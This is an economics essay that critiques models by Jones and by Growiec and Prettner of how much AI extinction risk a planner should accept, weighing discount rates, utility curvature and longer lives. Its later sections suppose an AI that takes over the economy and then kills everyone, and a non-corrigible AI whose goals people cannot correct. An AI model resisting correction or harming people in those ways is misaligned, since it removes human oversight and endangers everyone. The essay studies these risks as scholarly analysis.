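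The choice is between deploying AI permanently, at a one-time risk δ, and never deploying it. Jones calls this the Oppenheimer question, after the physicist who led the work on the first atomic bomb. If humanity survives, population and lifespans are the same whether or not AI is deployed.

### AI's average advantage

The risk cutoff, δ* = 1 − V₀/V₁, depends only on the ratio of V₁, the value of the whole future with AI if all goes well, to V₀, its value without AI. If u₀(t) and u₁(t) are flow utility at date t without and with AI, that ratio is

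V₁/V₀ = ∫ w(t) · [u₁(t)/u₀(t)] dt, where w(t) = e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u₀(t) / V₀

The weights w(t) add up to 1, so V₁/V₀ is a weighted average of how many times better life is with AI than without it at each date.

Lowering ρ, the pure rate of time preference, changes only the weight on each date. The weight on a date relative to one s years earlier is proportional to e^(−ρs), so a lower ρ shifts weight toward later dates. This raises the largest risk worth accepting if AI's advantage keeps growing and lowers it if the advantage shrinks.

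Within a single model, greater patience can also first raise the cutoff and then lower it. Suppose AI's advantage grows for 20 years and then fades. A very impatient planner cares mostly about the first few years, when the advantage is still small. As ρ falls, the planner gives more weight to the decades when the advantage is largest, and the cutoff rises. As ρ falls further, more of the weight goes to the centuries when the advantage has mostly gone, and the cutoff drops.

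A small cut in ρ raises V₁ by a larger proportion than V₀ if welfare comes later, on average, with AI than without it. Similarly, a fall in interest rates raises a bond's value by a larger proportion if its payments come later on average.

For example, suppose that ρ is 1 percent, population is constant and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, as in Jones's calibration. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the average date of discounted welfare is 125 years from now if the economy grows at 2 percent and 163 years from now if it grows at 10 percent, so a lower ρ raises the largest risk worth accepting for AI. With γ = 2 and an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once, the average date is 100 years from now with AI and 103 years without it. A lower ρ then slightly reduces the largest acceptable risk, because the AI delivers all its improvement on the first day.

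### Infinite wealth and the ceiling on utility

In slides from August 2025, Jones summarises the results of *The AI Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024) for an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year. A planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 33 percent risk of extinction, while a planner with a γ of 2 or 3 would accept 2 percent or less. Jones argues that people who already live well need more years to enjoy their lives rather than more goods.

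These figures differ from those in the 2023 working paper, where the cutoffs are 35 percent for γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic), 4.9 percent for γ = 2 and 1.9 percent for γ = 3. The tables are the same in Jones's September 2023 draft and the November version, so the change came later. A likely reason is that Jones revised how the model discounts. By April 2024, when Houlden described it, the model had separate discount rates for individuals and for later generations. In the working paper's formula, cutting the effective discount rate from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent would lower the cutoff for γ = 2 to 2 percent.

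The working paper has a single rate, which makes the effect of patience easier to follow. Take γ = 2 and set today's consumption to 1, so that flow utility is 7 − 1/c. People today are at 6, one unit below the ceiling. Without AI, consumption grows at a rate g₀ of 2 percent a year, and the gap between utility and its ceiling closes at the same rate, halving every 35 years. A singularity closes the gap at once. If r is the effective discount rate, the singularity adds

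∫ e^(−rt) · e^(−g₀t) dt = 1/(r + g₀)

to a future that is worth 7/r in total. The cutoff is the gain divided by the total:

δ* = (1/7) · r/(r + g₀)

For any γ above 1, the same steps lead to the formula in the working paper, where v is the value of a year of life today:

δ* = [1/(1 + (γ−1)v)] · [r/(r + (γ−1)g₀)]

The left-hand fraction is the cutoff for a society that would never grow without AI. The right-hand fraction reduces that cutoff because ordinary growth would eventually bring most of the same benefit without the risk.

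With a constant population, r equals ρ. For γ = 2 and v = 6, the cutoff is then 8.6 percent when ρ is 3 percent, 4.8 percent when ρ is 1 percent and 0.7 percent when ρ is 0.1 percent. The cutoff approaches zero as ρ approaches zero.

Measured in years of life at today's standard, infinite wealth is worth 3.3 years and the whole future with AI is worth 39 when ρ is 3 percent. When ρ is 0.1 percent, they are worth 7.9 and 1,167 years. However patient the planner is, the gain from infinite wealth can never exceed 8.3 years, because ordinary growth keeps narrowing the gap that AI would close, but the value of what extinction would destroy has no such limit. Houlden makes the same point by comparing generations. Without AI, 2 percent growth makes later generations richer than earlier ones, while in a singularity every generation is equally well off. Lowering the discount rate therefore raises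 the value of the future without AI more than it raises the value of a singularity.

Jones calculates the cutoffs at two effective rates, 2 percent and 0.55 percent, both allowing for births and deaths. If lifespans don't change, the lower rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent when γ is 3. Even when γ is 1.01, where the ceiling is extremely high, the cutoff for a singularity falls slightly, from 93 to 91 percent.

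When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption gives infinite utility, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, at any ρ. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1, which much of the economic literature also uses.

Under the formula, the cutoff also falls as a society gets richer. With γ = 2, doubling today's consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption and halves the cutoff. After growing at 2 percent for 35 years, a country would accept half as much risk for a singularity as it would today. A country with half of America's consumption per person would accept twice as much risk as America would.

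### When growth rises to 10 percent

Jones's singularity is a limiting case, and growth of 10 percent a year is closer to what some economists think possible. The table gives the cutoffs for both, calculated from the working paper's model with a constant population, ordinary growth of 2 percent and a year of life worth 6 years of consumption.

| Curvature and effect of AI | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.1% | As ρ approaches zero |
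|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, growth of 10% | 29% | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| γ = 2, growth of 10% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| γ = 2, singularity | 8.6% | 4.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| γ = 3, growth of 10% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| γ = 3, singularity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

With γ = 2 and growth of 10 percent, the advantage from AI starts at zero and peaks after 19 years, when life is 8.5 percent better than it would have been without AI. After a century it is only 2 percent better, because people without AI would by then be seven times richer than at the start and close to the ceiling on utility themselves. The largest risk worth accepting also rises and then falls as ρ increases, with a maximum of 5.7 percent at a ρ of 4.8 percent. Almost everyone in the dispute over discounting favours a lower rate than that, and in that range a more patient planner accepts less risk.

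Jones told Stanford GSB Insights in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024) that growth of 10 percent a year would be "just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true if utility has a ceiling, as it does when γ = 2. In that case, 10 percent growth provides 62 percent of the benefit of a singularity when ρ is 3 percent, and 79 percent when ρ is 0.1 percent. It is far from true with logarithmic utility, where the planner would accept a 29 percent risk for 10 percent growth but almost any risk for a singularity.

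Logarithmic utility also reverses the effect of patience. Each year of growth then adds the same amount to flow utility as the year before, 0.02 without AI and 0.10 with it. People who start at 6 are at 8 after a century without AI and at 16 with it, and the ratio keeps rising towards 5. Working out the two totals gives a simple cutoff, where g₁ is the growth rate with AI:

δ* = (g₁ − g₀)/(ρv + g₁)

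As ρ falls, v matters less and the cutoff rises towards 1 − g₀/g₁, or 80 percent. A planner with a ρ of 0.1 percent would accept a three-in-four chance of extinction, more than twice the risk a planner with a ρ of 3 percent would accept.

Patience therefore makes disagreements about γ matter more. A planner with logarithmic utility accepts about five times as much risk as a planner with γ = 2 when ρ is 3 percent, and 140 times as much when ρ is 0.1 percent. The gap widens because patient planners care most about the distant future, where the two utility functions differ most.

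Lowering ρ can also raise or lower the largest acceptable risk, depending on whether the economist changes γ too. If γ rises from 1 to 2.45 as ρ falls from 3 to 0.1 percent, which keeps the model consistent with a 5 percent return on capital, the cutoff for 10 percent growth drops from 29 percent to 0.3 percent. If γ stays at 1, the same reduction in ρ raises the cutoff from 29 to 75 percent.

The boundary between these cases is less sharp than it looks, because a planner with γ = 1.01 behaves much like one with logarithmic utility at any ρ that people actually propose, apart from zero. Utility has a ceiling when γ = 1.01, so the cutoff must eventually fall to zero as ρ does. But for 10 percent growth, as ρ falls, the cutoff first rises from 28 percent at a ρ of 3 percent to a peak of 62 percent at a ρ of about 0.2 percent, and it is still 60 percent at a ρ of 0.1 percent.

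### Growiec and Prettner's estimates

Growiec and Prettner consider faster growth and a wider range of γ. In the April 2026 version of their paper, AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. With some probability, its goals conflict with human welfare and everyone dies immediately. Otherwise, humanity survives and consumption grows forever at 5 to 40 percent a year, compared with 1.75 percent without AI. They expect growth of about 20 to 30 percent, because a fully automated economy could expand about as fast as it adds computing power. The table gives the highest probability of immediate extinction that their planner would accept for 30 percent growth.

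| Curvature | ρ = 5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.7 | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% | not defined |
| γ = 1 | 34% | 45% | 69% | 88% |
| γ = 1.5 | 0.278% | 0.280% | 0.217% | 0.080% |
| γ = 2 | 0.0013% | 0.0012% | 0.0007% | 0.0002% |

If their planner counts total welfare, the rates in the table are effective rates. The right-hand column could then describe a planner with a ρ of 0.7 percent and a population growing by 0.5 percent a year.

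Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because a lower ρ raises the discounted value of everything people could consume in a fast-growing economy. That is correct, but a lower ρ also raises the value of the future without AI. With logarithmic utility, the future with AI gains by a larger proportion, so the cutoff rises. With γ = 1.5, the cutoff hardly changes as ρ falls from 5 percent to 3 percent, then drops by more than two-thirds by the time ρ reaches 0.2 percent. At all five growth rates they consider, the cutoffs for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 are lowest when the planner is most patient. Their general statement about patience therefore does not hold for the planner they consider most realistic, since they prefer a γ above 1.

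The paper misstates the acceptable risk in two places. For the central case, with γ = 1.5, a ρ of 3 percent and 30 percent growth, one passage gives about 0.0028 percent. The correct figure is 0.28 percent, which appears in the later discussion. For γ = 1.5, a ρ of 1 percent and 5 percent growth, the paper repeats the value for 10 percent growth, 0.17 percent, but its model gives 0.11 percent. Neither mistake affects the overall pattern.

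The table has "not defined" where both futures have infinite value, because the ratio between them then has no meaning. With γ = 0.7, flow utility eventually grows at 0.3 times the growth rate of consumption. Ordinary growth of 1.75 percent therefore makes utility grow at about 0.5 percent a year. That is more than the 0.2 percent ρ, so even the future without AI has infinite value. At higher values of ρ, the future without AI has finite value, but the future with 30 percent growth still has infinite value. Any chance of infinite value outweighs a finite value, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

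When the ratio is undefined, the planner can still compare the two options with a method economists sometimes use for infinite futures, which is to add up welfare to a fixed date and then move that date later and later. If one option is ahead at every date beyond a certain point, it is the better choice. With γ = 0.7, the gamble on AI eventually moves ahead whatever the risk, as long as survival is possible. With γ = 2 and no discounting, the safe future eventually moves ahead however small the risk, even if the gamble could produce a singularity. For logarithmic utility, the method gives a cutoff of 80 percent in Jones's model with 10 percent growth. These answers agree with what happens to the cutoffs as ρ approaches zero, so the direction of patience's effect on the choice is not an artifact of the infinite sums.

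### How much a year of life is worth

For γ = 2, Jones's planner would accept a risk of several percent for very fast growth, while Growiec and Prettner's would refuse a risk of one in 50,000. The gap comes from the value each model assigns to being alive, not from different discounting or slower expected growth from AI in Growiec and Prettner's model.

Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, based on evidence on how people treat risks of death. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, so the value they give a year of life depends on how far above subsistence people are today.

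With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is log C₀, where C₀ is today's consumption in units of subsistence. Their cutoff of 33.7 percent at a ρ of 5 percent and 30 percent growth implies that they used a log C₀ of about 10.76, which makes C₀ about 47,000. If an average American consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would cost 85 cents a year. The figure would make more sense as annual consumption in dollars than as a multiple of subsistence.

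This has a modest effect when utility is logarithmic, because a year of life is then worth 10.8 years of consumption. The effect grows quickly with curvature, and at γ = 1.5 a year of life is worth 2(√C₀ − 1), or about 430 years of consumption. That would put the value of a 40-year-old American's life at roughly $690 million, compared with Jones's $10 million. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. No evidence on how people treat ordinary risks supports values that large.

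The two approaches could easily agree. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption if people today consume 16 times the subsistence minimum. For the average American, subsistence would then be $2,500 a year, which is much more plausible than 85 cents. The next table shows the recalculated cutoffs for 30 percent growth on this basis, keeping Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions.

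| Curvature | Value of a year of life in the original, in years of consumption | ρ = 5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 10.8 | 47% | 59% | 78% | 91% |
| γ = 1.5 | about 430 | 16% | 16% | 12% | 4.3% |
| γ = 2 | about 47,000 | 8.7% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 1.4% |

In Growiec and Prettner's central case, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to 16 percent. They conclude that a planner with a realistic γ would avoid advanced AI in nearly all of their scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. For immediate extinction, that conclusion depends heavily on the 47,000 figure. After the correction, lowering ρ still raises the cutoff when utility is logarithmic, and still lowers it when γ is 1.5 or 2 and ρ is near zero.

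The corrected figures also show when a dispute about ρ would change the decision. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of leading AI companies have put the risk of extinction at about 10 to 25 percent. If the risk were 10 percent, a planner with logarithmic utility would deploy AI at every ρ in the table, and a planner with γ = 2 would refuse at every ρ. Time preference would change the decision only at γ = 1.5, where the planner would deploy at a ρ of 1 percent or more and refuse at 0.2 percent. If the risk were 25 percent, the planner with γ = 1.5 would also refuse at every ρ, so the decision would depend only on γ.

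### If growth does not last forever

A planner with a ρ of 0.2 percent gives more than a third of the total weight to what happens after year 500, even if life never improves. All the cutoffs above assume that growth continues at a constant rate past that point. This is a strong assumption about both futures, and changing it can weaken or reverse the effect of patience.

A very patient planner refuses almost any risk only if people would eventually become extremely rich without AI. Growiec and Prettner point out that ageing populations and diminishing returns to research could slow ordinary growth, although less advanced AI might offset this. If the economy would not grow at all without advanced AI, people would never approach the ceiling on their own, and with γ = 2 the cutoff for a singularity would be 14 percent at every ρ. If ordinary growth continued at 2 percent for a century and then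 stopped, a singularity would leave later generations permanently about 2 percent better off. The cutoff would still be 8.6 percent at a ρ of 3 percent, but at a ρ of 0.1 percent it would be 2.3 percent instead of 0.7 percent. It would approach 1.9 percent as ρ approached zero.

The high cutoffs for logarithmic utility depend even more on the distant future. Growth of 30 percent a year for 500 years would multiply consumption by about 10⁶⁵, and it is hard to imagine what people could consume on that scale. Suppose instead that AI delivers 30 percent growth for 50 years, after which growth returns to 1.75 percent. People would still be more than a million times richer than without AI. But later growth adds the same amount to utility in both futures, so AI's proportional advantage in utility slowly shrinks.

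With a year of life worth 6 years of consumption, the cutoff in this case rises from 45 percent to 53 percent as ρ falls from 5 percent to 3 percent, and reaches 59 percent when ρ is 1 percent. At lower values of ρ the cutoff falls, to 48 percent when ρ is 0.2 percent and 37 percent when ρ is 0.1 percent, and it approaches zero as ρ approaches zero. Under logarithmic utility, a planner with a near-zero ρ will therefore accept more risk than one with a market-based rate only if AI keeps the economy growing faster for far longer than 50 years.

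## The effect of longer lives

When utility has a ceiling, even infinite wealth makes a year of life only slightly better, but the value of extra years has no ceiling because the planner's formula counts two good years as twice as valuable as one. An AI that could make the economy grow by 10 percent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones finds that the planner would take far larger risks for such an AI than for one that brings only wealth, and that a lower discount rate makes the planner more willing to take them. If AI brings only wealth, a lower discount rate makes the planner less willing to take risks.

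### Trading lives for lives

Suppose people face a 1 percent chance of dying each year at every age, so they live 100 years on average. If AI halves that chance, they live 200 years on average. Someone who weights every year of life equally would accept up to a 50 percent risk of dying at launch, since half of 200 is 100. Someone who discounts their own future at 1 percent a year would accept at most a 25 percent risk, because many of the extra years come late and life is worth 50 discounted years without AI and 67 with it. Bostrom's calculation for people already alive starts from a similar comparison of life expectancies.

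Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, summarises the choice as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption". Jones says mortality and extinction risk are in the same units, because the planner cares only about each person's total risk of dying.

Jones's example uses the same fall in mortality, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year. The table gives the largest acceptable one-time risk when AI also causes a singularity. Jones varies ρ − b, the pure rate of time preference minus the birth rate.

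| Curvature | ρ − b = 1%, mortality unchanged | ρ − b = 1%, mortality halved | ρ − b = −0.45%, mortality unchanged | ρ − b = −0.45%, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| γ = 2 | 7% | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| γ = 3 | 3% | 27% | 1% | 91% |

At the baseline rate, most of the increase in the cutoff comes from longevity. With γ = 2, an AI that halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent would justify a risk of up to 26 percent. If the AI also brought a singularity with infinite wealth, the cutoff would rise only to 30 percent, and with 10 percent growth instead of a singularity, it would be 29 percent.

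### From 30 percent to 91 percent

Lower mortality makes the population grow faster, which reduces the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m, in the future with AI. Let r₀ be the effective rate without AI and r₁ the rate with it. For γ = 2 and ordinary growth of g₀, the cutoff in the singularity case follows from

1 − δ* = r₁/r₀ − (1/7) · r₁/(r₀ + g₀)

The first term on the right-hand side reflects longer lives, and the second adds the benefit of infinite wealth. At the baseline, r₀ is 2 percent and r₁ is 1.5 percent, so the right-hand side is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 and the cutoff is 30 percent. When ρ − b falls to −0.45 percent, r₀ is 0.55 percent and r₁ is 0.05 percent, so the right-hand side is 0.091 − 0.003 = 0.088 and the cutoff is 91 percent.

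Mortality falls by half a percentage point in both cases. This cuts the effective discount rate by a quarter at the baseline rate of time preference and by ten-elevenths at the lower one. The next table shows how the value of each future, measured in years of present utility, changes as the effective rate with AI approaches zero.

| ρ − b | Effective rate without AI | Effective rate with AI | Future without AI | Future with AI | Cutoff |
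|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 54 years | 78 years | 30% |
| 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 111 years | 233 years | 52% |
| −0.25% | 0.75% | 0.25% | 150 years | 467 years | 68% |
| −0.45% | 0.55% | 0.05% | 206 years | 2,333 years | 91% |
| −0.49% | 0.51% | 0.01% | 222 years | 11,667 years | 98% |

Jones chose −0.45 percent to keep the value of both futures finite. At −0.5 percent the future with AI has infinite value, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. The acceptable risk therefore rises from 91 percent toward 100 as the rate falls from −0.45 to −0.5 percent, so a slightly different rate would have given a noticeably different answer.

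The lower rate, ρ − b = −0.45 percent, is also less extreme than it looks. If the population would be stable without AI, the birth rate b is 1 percent, so ρ is 0.55 percent. The discounting experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues gave a median ρ of 0.5 percent, and at that rate the planner would accept any risk below 100 percent.

harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, points out that the acceptable risk rises in a straight line with population growth after AI. With γ = 2, each extra tenth of a percentage point of growth adds 4.6 points to the cutoff at Jones's baseline and 17.6 points at the lower discount rate. harsimony then gives extra people less than proportional value. In an example where AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, this reduces the acceptable risk from 52 percent to as little as 8 percent. A planner who cares only about average welfare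 at each moment would give no credit for longer lives at all, since they add people without making anyone's year better.

### Longer lives or more people

Jones holds the birth rate constant as a share of the population, so people who live twice as long have twice as many children, or four per couple instead of two. The population grows by 0.5 percent a year forever, and after 2,000 years it is about 22,000 times its present size. At an effective rate of 0.05 percent, more than a third of the value of the future with AI comes after that date.

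Jones addresses the concern that this assumption drives the result, saying that it is "not important". The supporting example has a fixed number of births each year, a fixed lifespan and no discounting. Doubling the lifespan then permanently doubles the population, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

The example shows that a planner can accept very large risks for longer lives without endless population growth. But this planner would accept at most a 50 percent risk for a doubling of lifespans, and only at a discount rate of zero. In the original example, the planner accepts 91 percent at a positive rate. If the number of births per year in that example is fixed at the level that keeps the population stable without AI, and everything else stays the same, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 91 to 34 percent at that rate and from 30 to 23 percent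 at the baseline rate. Lower discounting still raises the acceptable risk, but by 11 points instead of 61.

Which assumption is better depends on how people who expect to live for 200 years would plan their families. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) compares several models of fertility, including one in which social norms determine how many children a family wants. If those norms stayed the same, longer lives would not lead to more children, and a constant number of births would be the better assumption.

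### Whose impatience matters

With a single ρ, lowering the discount rate makes the planner give more weight both to later generations and to the later years of each person's life. Only the second effect makes longevity more valuable relative to what extinction would destroy.

To separate them, let ρₚ again be the planner's rate between birth dates and ρᵢ individuals' own rate. Suppose that B people are born each year and that flow utility is close to its ceiling, ū, with or without AI. A newborn who faces mortality m has an expected lifetime welfare of

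U = ∫ e^(−(ρᵢ+m)a) · ū da = ū/(ρᵢ + m)

where a is age. All later generations together are then worth B·U/ρₚ. AI changes U and leaves B and ρₚ alone, so both cancel when the planner compares the two futures. People already alive do not upset this result, because constant mortality means that their remaining lives lengthen in the same proportion. The cutoff is

δ* = 1 − (ρᵢ + m₁)/(ρᵢ + m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are mortality without and with AI. Halving mortality from 1 percent gives a cutoff of 50 percent when ρᵢ is zero and 25 percent when ρᵢ is 1 percent. The planner's own rate makes no difference, for the same reason that it cancelled in Ord's proof: AI makes every generation's lifetime better by the same factor.

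This table compares the ways of lowering the rate. It covers only the gain from halved mortality. Utility is at its ceiling in both futures, and the starting population would be stable without AI.

| Assumption about births and impatience | Rate of 3% | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant birth rate, ρₚ and ρᵢ fall together | 17% | 50% | any risk below 100% |
| Constant number of births, ρₚ and ρᵢ fall together | 12.5% | 25% | 45% |
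| Constant number of births, only ρₚ falls, ρᵢ stays at 3% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Constant number of births, only ρₚ falls, ρᵢ stays at 1% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The usual ethical case for a near-zero rate concerns people born later, so it supports lowering ρₚ. A planner who accepts it and respects people's impatience about their own lives has no reason to take more risk for longevity. If that planner also counts the benefits of wealth, a lower ρₚ slightly reduces the acceptable risk, because ordinary growth would make later generations rich anyway. With γ = 2, a singularity and a ρᵢ of 1 percent, the cutoff for people born from now on falls from 28 percent when ρₚ is 3 percent to 25 percent when it is 0.1 percent.

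Houlden reports that the later version of Jones's model, which has these two rates, gives a risk cutoff of 25 percent for an AI that doubles a life expectancy of 100 years when individuals discount their own lives at 1 percent. In July 2025 slides on the published paper, Jones also gives about 25 percent for γ = 3 and adds that this is "true even if the social discount rate falls to zero". In the 2023 draft, which had a single rate, the cutoff for the same γ rose from 27 to 91 percent as discounting fell. The later figure fits the two-rate formula, so Jones appears to have replaced the claim that patience makes enormous risks acceptable with the more modest claim that patience does not make a 25 percent risk unacceptable.

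Using two rates also has a drawback. *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (Eden, 2023) shows that a planner who cares equally about all generations, but respects individual impatience, should favour the young over the old. Impatient people prefer to consume more when young and less when old, so shifting resources towards the young benefits every later generation, though it hurts people who are old now. If individuals discount at 4 percent and utility is logarithmic, the best policy gives an 80-year-old about a tenth of what a 20-year-old consumes.

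In a society where people live to 200, the same reasoning implies that with γ = 2, a ρᵢ of 1 percent and a ρₚ of zero, an 80-year-old should consume about 74 percent as much as a 20-year-old, and a 180-year-old about 45 percent as much. A planner who finds this unfair to the old could treat all ages alike by setting both rates to zero, but would then also accept a 50 percent risk of extinction to halve mortality.

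Evidence on individual impatience does not settle the number either. Eden lists estimates from zero or below to more than 20 percent a year. The formula gives a cutoff of 10 percent when ρᵢ is 4 percent, and 2.4 percent when ρᵢ is 20 percent. The estimates Eden lists come from choices about consumption, and people may be more patient about staying alive than about spending money.

The cutoff also depends on the ages at which people die. With constant mortality, more than a fifth of people die before they are 25, so halving mortality saves many years early in life. If everyone instead died at exactly 100 without AI and 200 with it, all the extra years would come after age 100. For newborns with a ρᵢ of 3 percent, the cutoff would be 5 percent instead of 12.5 percent. With a ρᵢ of 1 percent, it would be 27 percent, close to the 25 percent under constant mortality.

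### If medicine would improve anyway

Jones assumes that without AI, ordinary economic growth would continue but mortality would stay at 1 percent forever. A patient planner rejects a risky singularity because people would eventually become rich without it. People could also eventually live long lives without it.

Suppose that ordinary medical research would halve mortality after 100 years. AI would bring the improvement forward by a century, and people born after those 100 years would gain nothing from it. With a constant number of births and a ρᵢ of 1 percent, the cutoff for people born after deployment is 17 percent at a ρₚ of 3 percent, 10 percent at 1 percent and 1.4 percent at 0.1 percent. It approaches zero as ρₚ does. A more patient planner should therefore accept less risk, as with wealth when utility has a ceiling. A patient planner should accept a large risk for the sake of longer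 lives only if AI gives people years that they would otherwise never get, or would get only in the very distant future.

### Future generations and the case against symmetry

In the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, one commenter objects that Jones neglects the vast future that extinction would destroy, and so greatly overvalues risky options. Jones's formula does count later generations as lost, but it also gives them longer lives if AI succeeds, so their number need not affect the cutoff for acceptable risk. A vast future in space would lower that cutoff if humanity could reach it without taking the gamble on AI, but would raise it if only advanced AI could make that future possible.

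The objection is stronger against treating a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99 percent of people and killing everybody is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and killing 99 percent, because only extinction rules out all later generations.

As Alexandrie and Eden point out, this argument depends on the population recovering from the smaller catastrophe, and in Jones's model it does not recover. With a constant birth rate, killing a tenth of the population leaves every later generation a tenth smaller, so the expected loss is the same as from a 10 percent chance of extinction. With a constant number of births, the population recovers, and the chance of extinction is worse by a factor of (ρ + m₀)/ρ when everyone uses the same rate. That makes it a third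 worse than the smaller catastrophe at a ρ of 3 percent and 11 times as bad at 0.1 percent.

Fertility models do not settle whether a population would recover from a disaster. Alexandrie, summarising a 2025 chapter written with Eden, distinguishes disasters that kill people but spare machines and buildings from those that destroy everything in proportion. After the first kind, only a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, clearly predicts recovery. After the second kind, none of their three models clearly predicts it, at least if the disaster destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

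Some people would consider extinction worse even if the expected number of lives lost were the same, because it would also end every culture and project that people hoped to pass on. Jones acknowledges that this common feeling could justify lower cutoffs. If, for example, the planner treated extinction as an additional loss equal to the whole value of the future without AI, a cutoff of 25 percent would fall to 14 percent and one of 50 percent to 33 percent. The 91 percent cutoff would fall only to 84 percent, because the penalty is small compared with the value of the enormous population that Jones's original example assumes.

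## Extinction risk spread over time

Most of the risks considered so far arrive at the moment of deployment, but AI could also bring decades of rapid growth and then a catastrophe. A planner with a high pure rate of time preference, ρ, discounts that catastrophe heavily because it comes late, so a lower ρ counts against AI. Alternatively, the world may already be dangerous without advanced AI, so that giving up on further progress would not make humanity safe. A lower ρ then often favours faster progress.

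### Growth now, extinction later

Growiec and Prettner imagine an AI that takes over the economy, makes it grow rapidly and then kills everyone on a known date, T. They calculate how distant that date must be for the planner to find the bargain as good as a future without AI. If u₀(t) and u₁(t) are flow utility without and with AI, the planner is indifferent when

∫ e^(−ρt) · [u₁(t) − u₀(t)] dt, from 0 to T = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u₀(t) dt, from T to infinity

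The left-hand side is what people gain from AI while they are alive. The right-hand side is the value of the lives people would have had after T without AI. Every gain comes before every loss, so a lower ρ makes adopting AI less worthwhile, whatever the curvature of utility, γ.

The table gives the earliest acceptable date of extinction, in years after deployment, if AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. The first row for each γ is Growiec and Prettner's result. These results, like their cutoffs for immediate extinction, depend on very high values for a year of life, so the second row repeats the calculation with Jones's value of 6 years of consumption.

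| Curvature | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | ρ = 5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 10.8 | 30 | 42 | 85 | 267 |
| γ = 1 | 6 | 25 | 34 | 70 | 238 |
| γ = 1.5 | about 430 | 118 | 196 | 613 | 3,567 |
| γ = 1.5 | 6 | 38 | 63 | 214 | 1,571 |
| γ = 2 | about 47,000 | 225 | 379 | 1,186 | 6,551 |
| γ = 2 | 6 | 49 | 85 | 305 | 2,145 |

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and a ρ of 5 percent, the planner would accept the certain death of everyone in 30 years in exchange for growth that makes people about 8,000 times richer by then. Most of those alive at the start would lose years of their lives. A planner with a ρ of zero would refuse this exchange however distant the date of extinction, because a finite period of wealth cannot make up for losing an endless future.

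When utility is bounded, these dates follow almost directly from the cutoffs for immediate extinction. With γ = 1.5, people soon become so rich that their flow utility is nearly constant, so the share of the future's value that lies beyond time T is about e^(−ρT). Certain extinction at T is therefore about as bad as an e^(−ρT) chance of extinction today. At a ρ of 3 percent, extinction in 196 years is equivalent to an immediate risk of 0.28 percent, the largest that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept.

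Greater patience can make the same planner more or less willing to adopt AI, depending on when extinction would come. With logarithmic utility, a lower ρ raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction, because AI's advantage keeps growing for those who survive. If extinction is certain to come later, nobody enjoys the advantage after that date, so lowering ρ from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the time the planner requires before extinction from 30 to 267 years.

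The share of consumption that the planner would give up for safety also depends much more on ρ when extinction is distant than when it is immediate. With logarithmic utility and 30 percent growth, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up 27 percent of consumption every year to avoid certain extinction in a century if ρ is 5 percent, 92 percent if ρ is 3 percent, and almost all of it if ρ is 1 percent. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 81 percent if ρ is 5 percent and 98 percent if ρ is 1 percent.

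### A chance of extinction in 50 years

Later extinction may be only a possibility. An AI might start with good goals but turn out not to be corrigible, meaning that people could not correct those goals if they discovered a mistake or if circumstances changed. Growiec and Prettner suppose that such an AI would cause extinction after 50 years, and calculate the largest acceptable chance of this happening. (They also include a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction, which makes little difference here.)

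The largest acceptable chance of extinction in year 50 is roughly the cutoff for immediate extinction divided by the share of the AI future's value that lies beyond year 50. Lowering ρ always raises that share, but it can also raise the cutoff. With logarithmic utility and 30 percent growth, the share is 16 percent at a ρ of 5 percent, 83 percent at 1 percent and 99 percent at 0.2 percent. The cutoff rises more slowly at first, from 34 to 69 and then 88 percent. As ρ falls, the planner therefore becomes more cautious and then slightly less so, accepting certain extinction in 50 years at a ρ of 5 or 3 percent, an 84 percent chance at 1 percent and an 89 percent chance at 0.2 percent.

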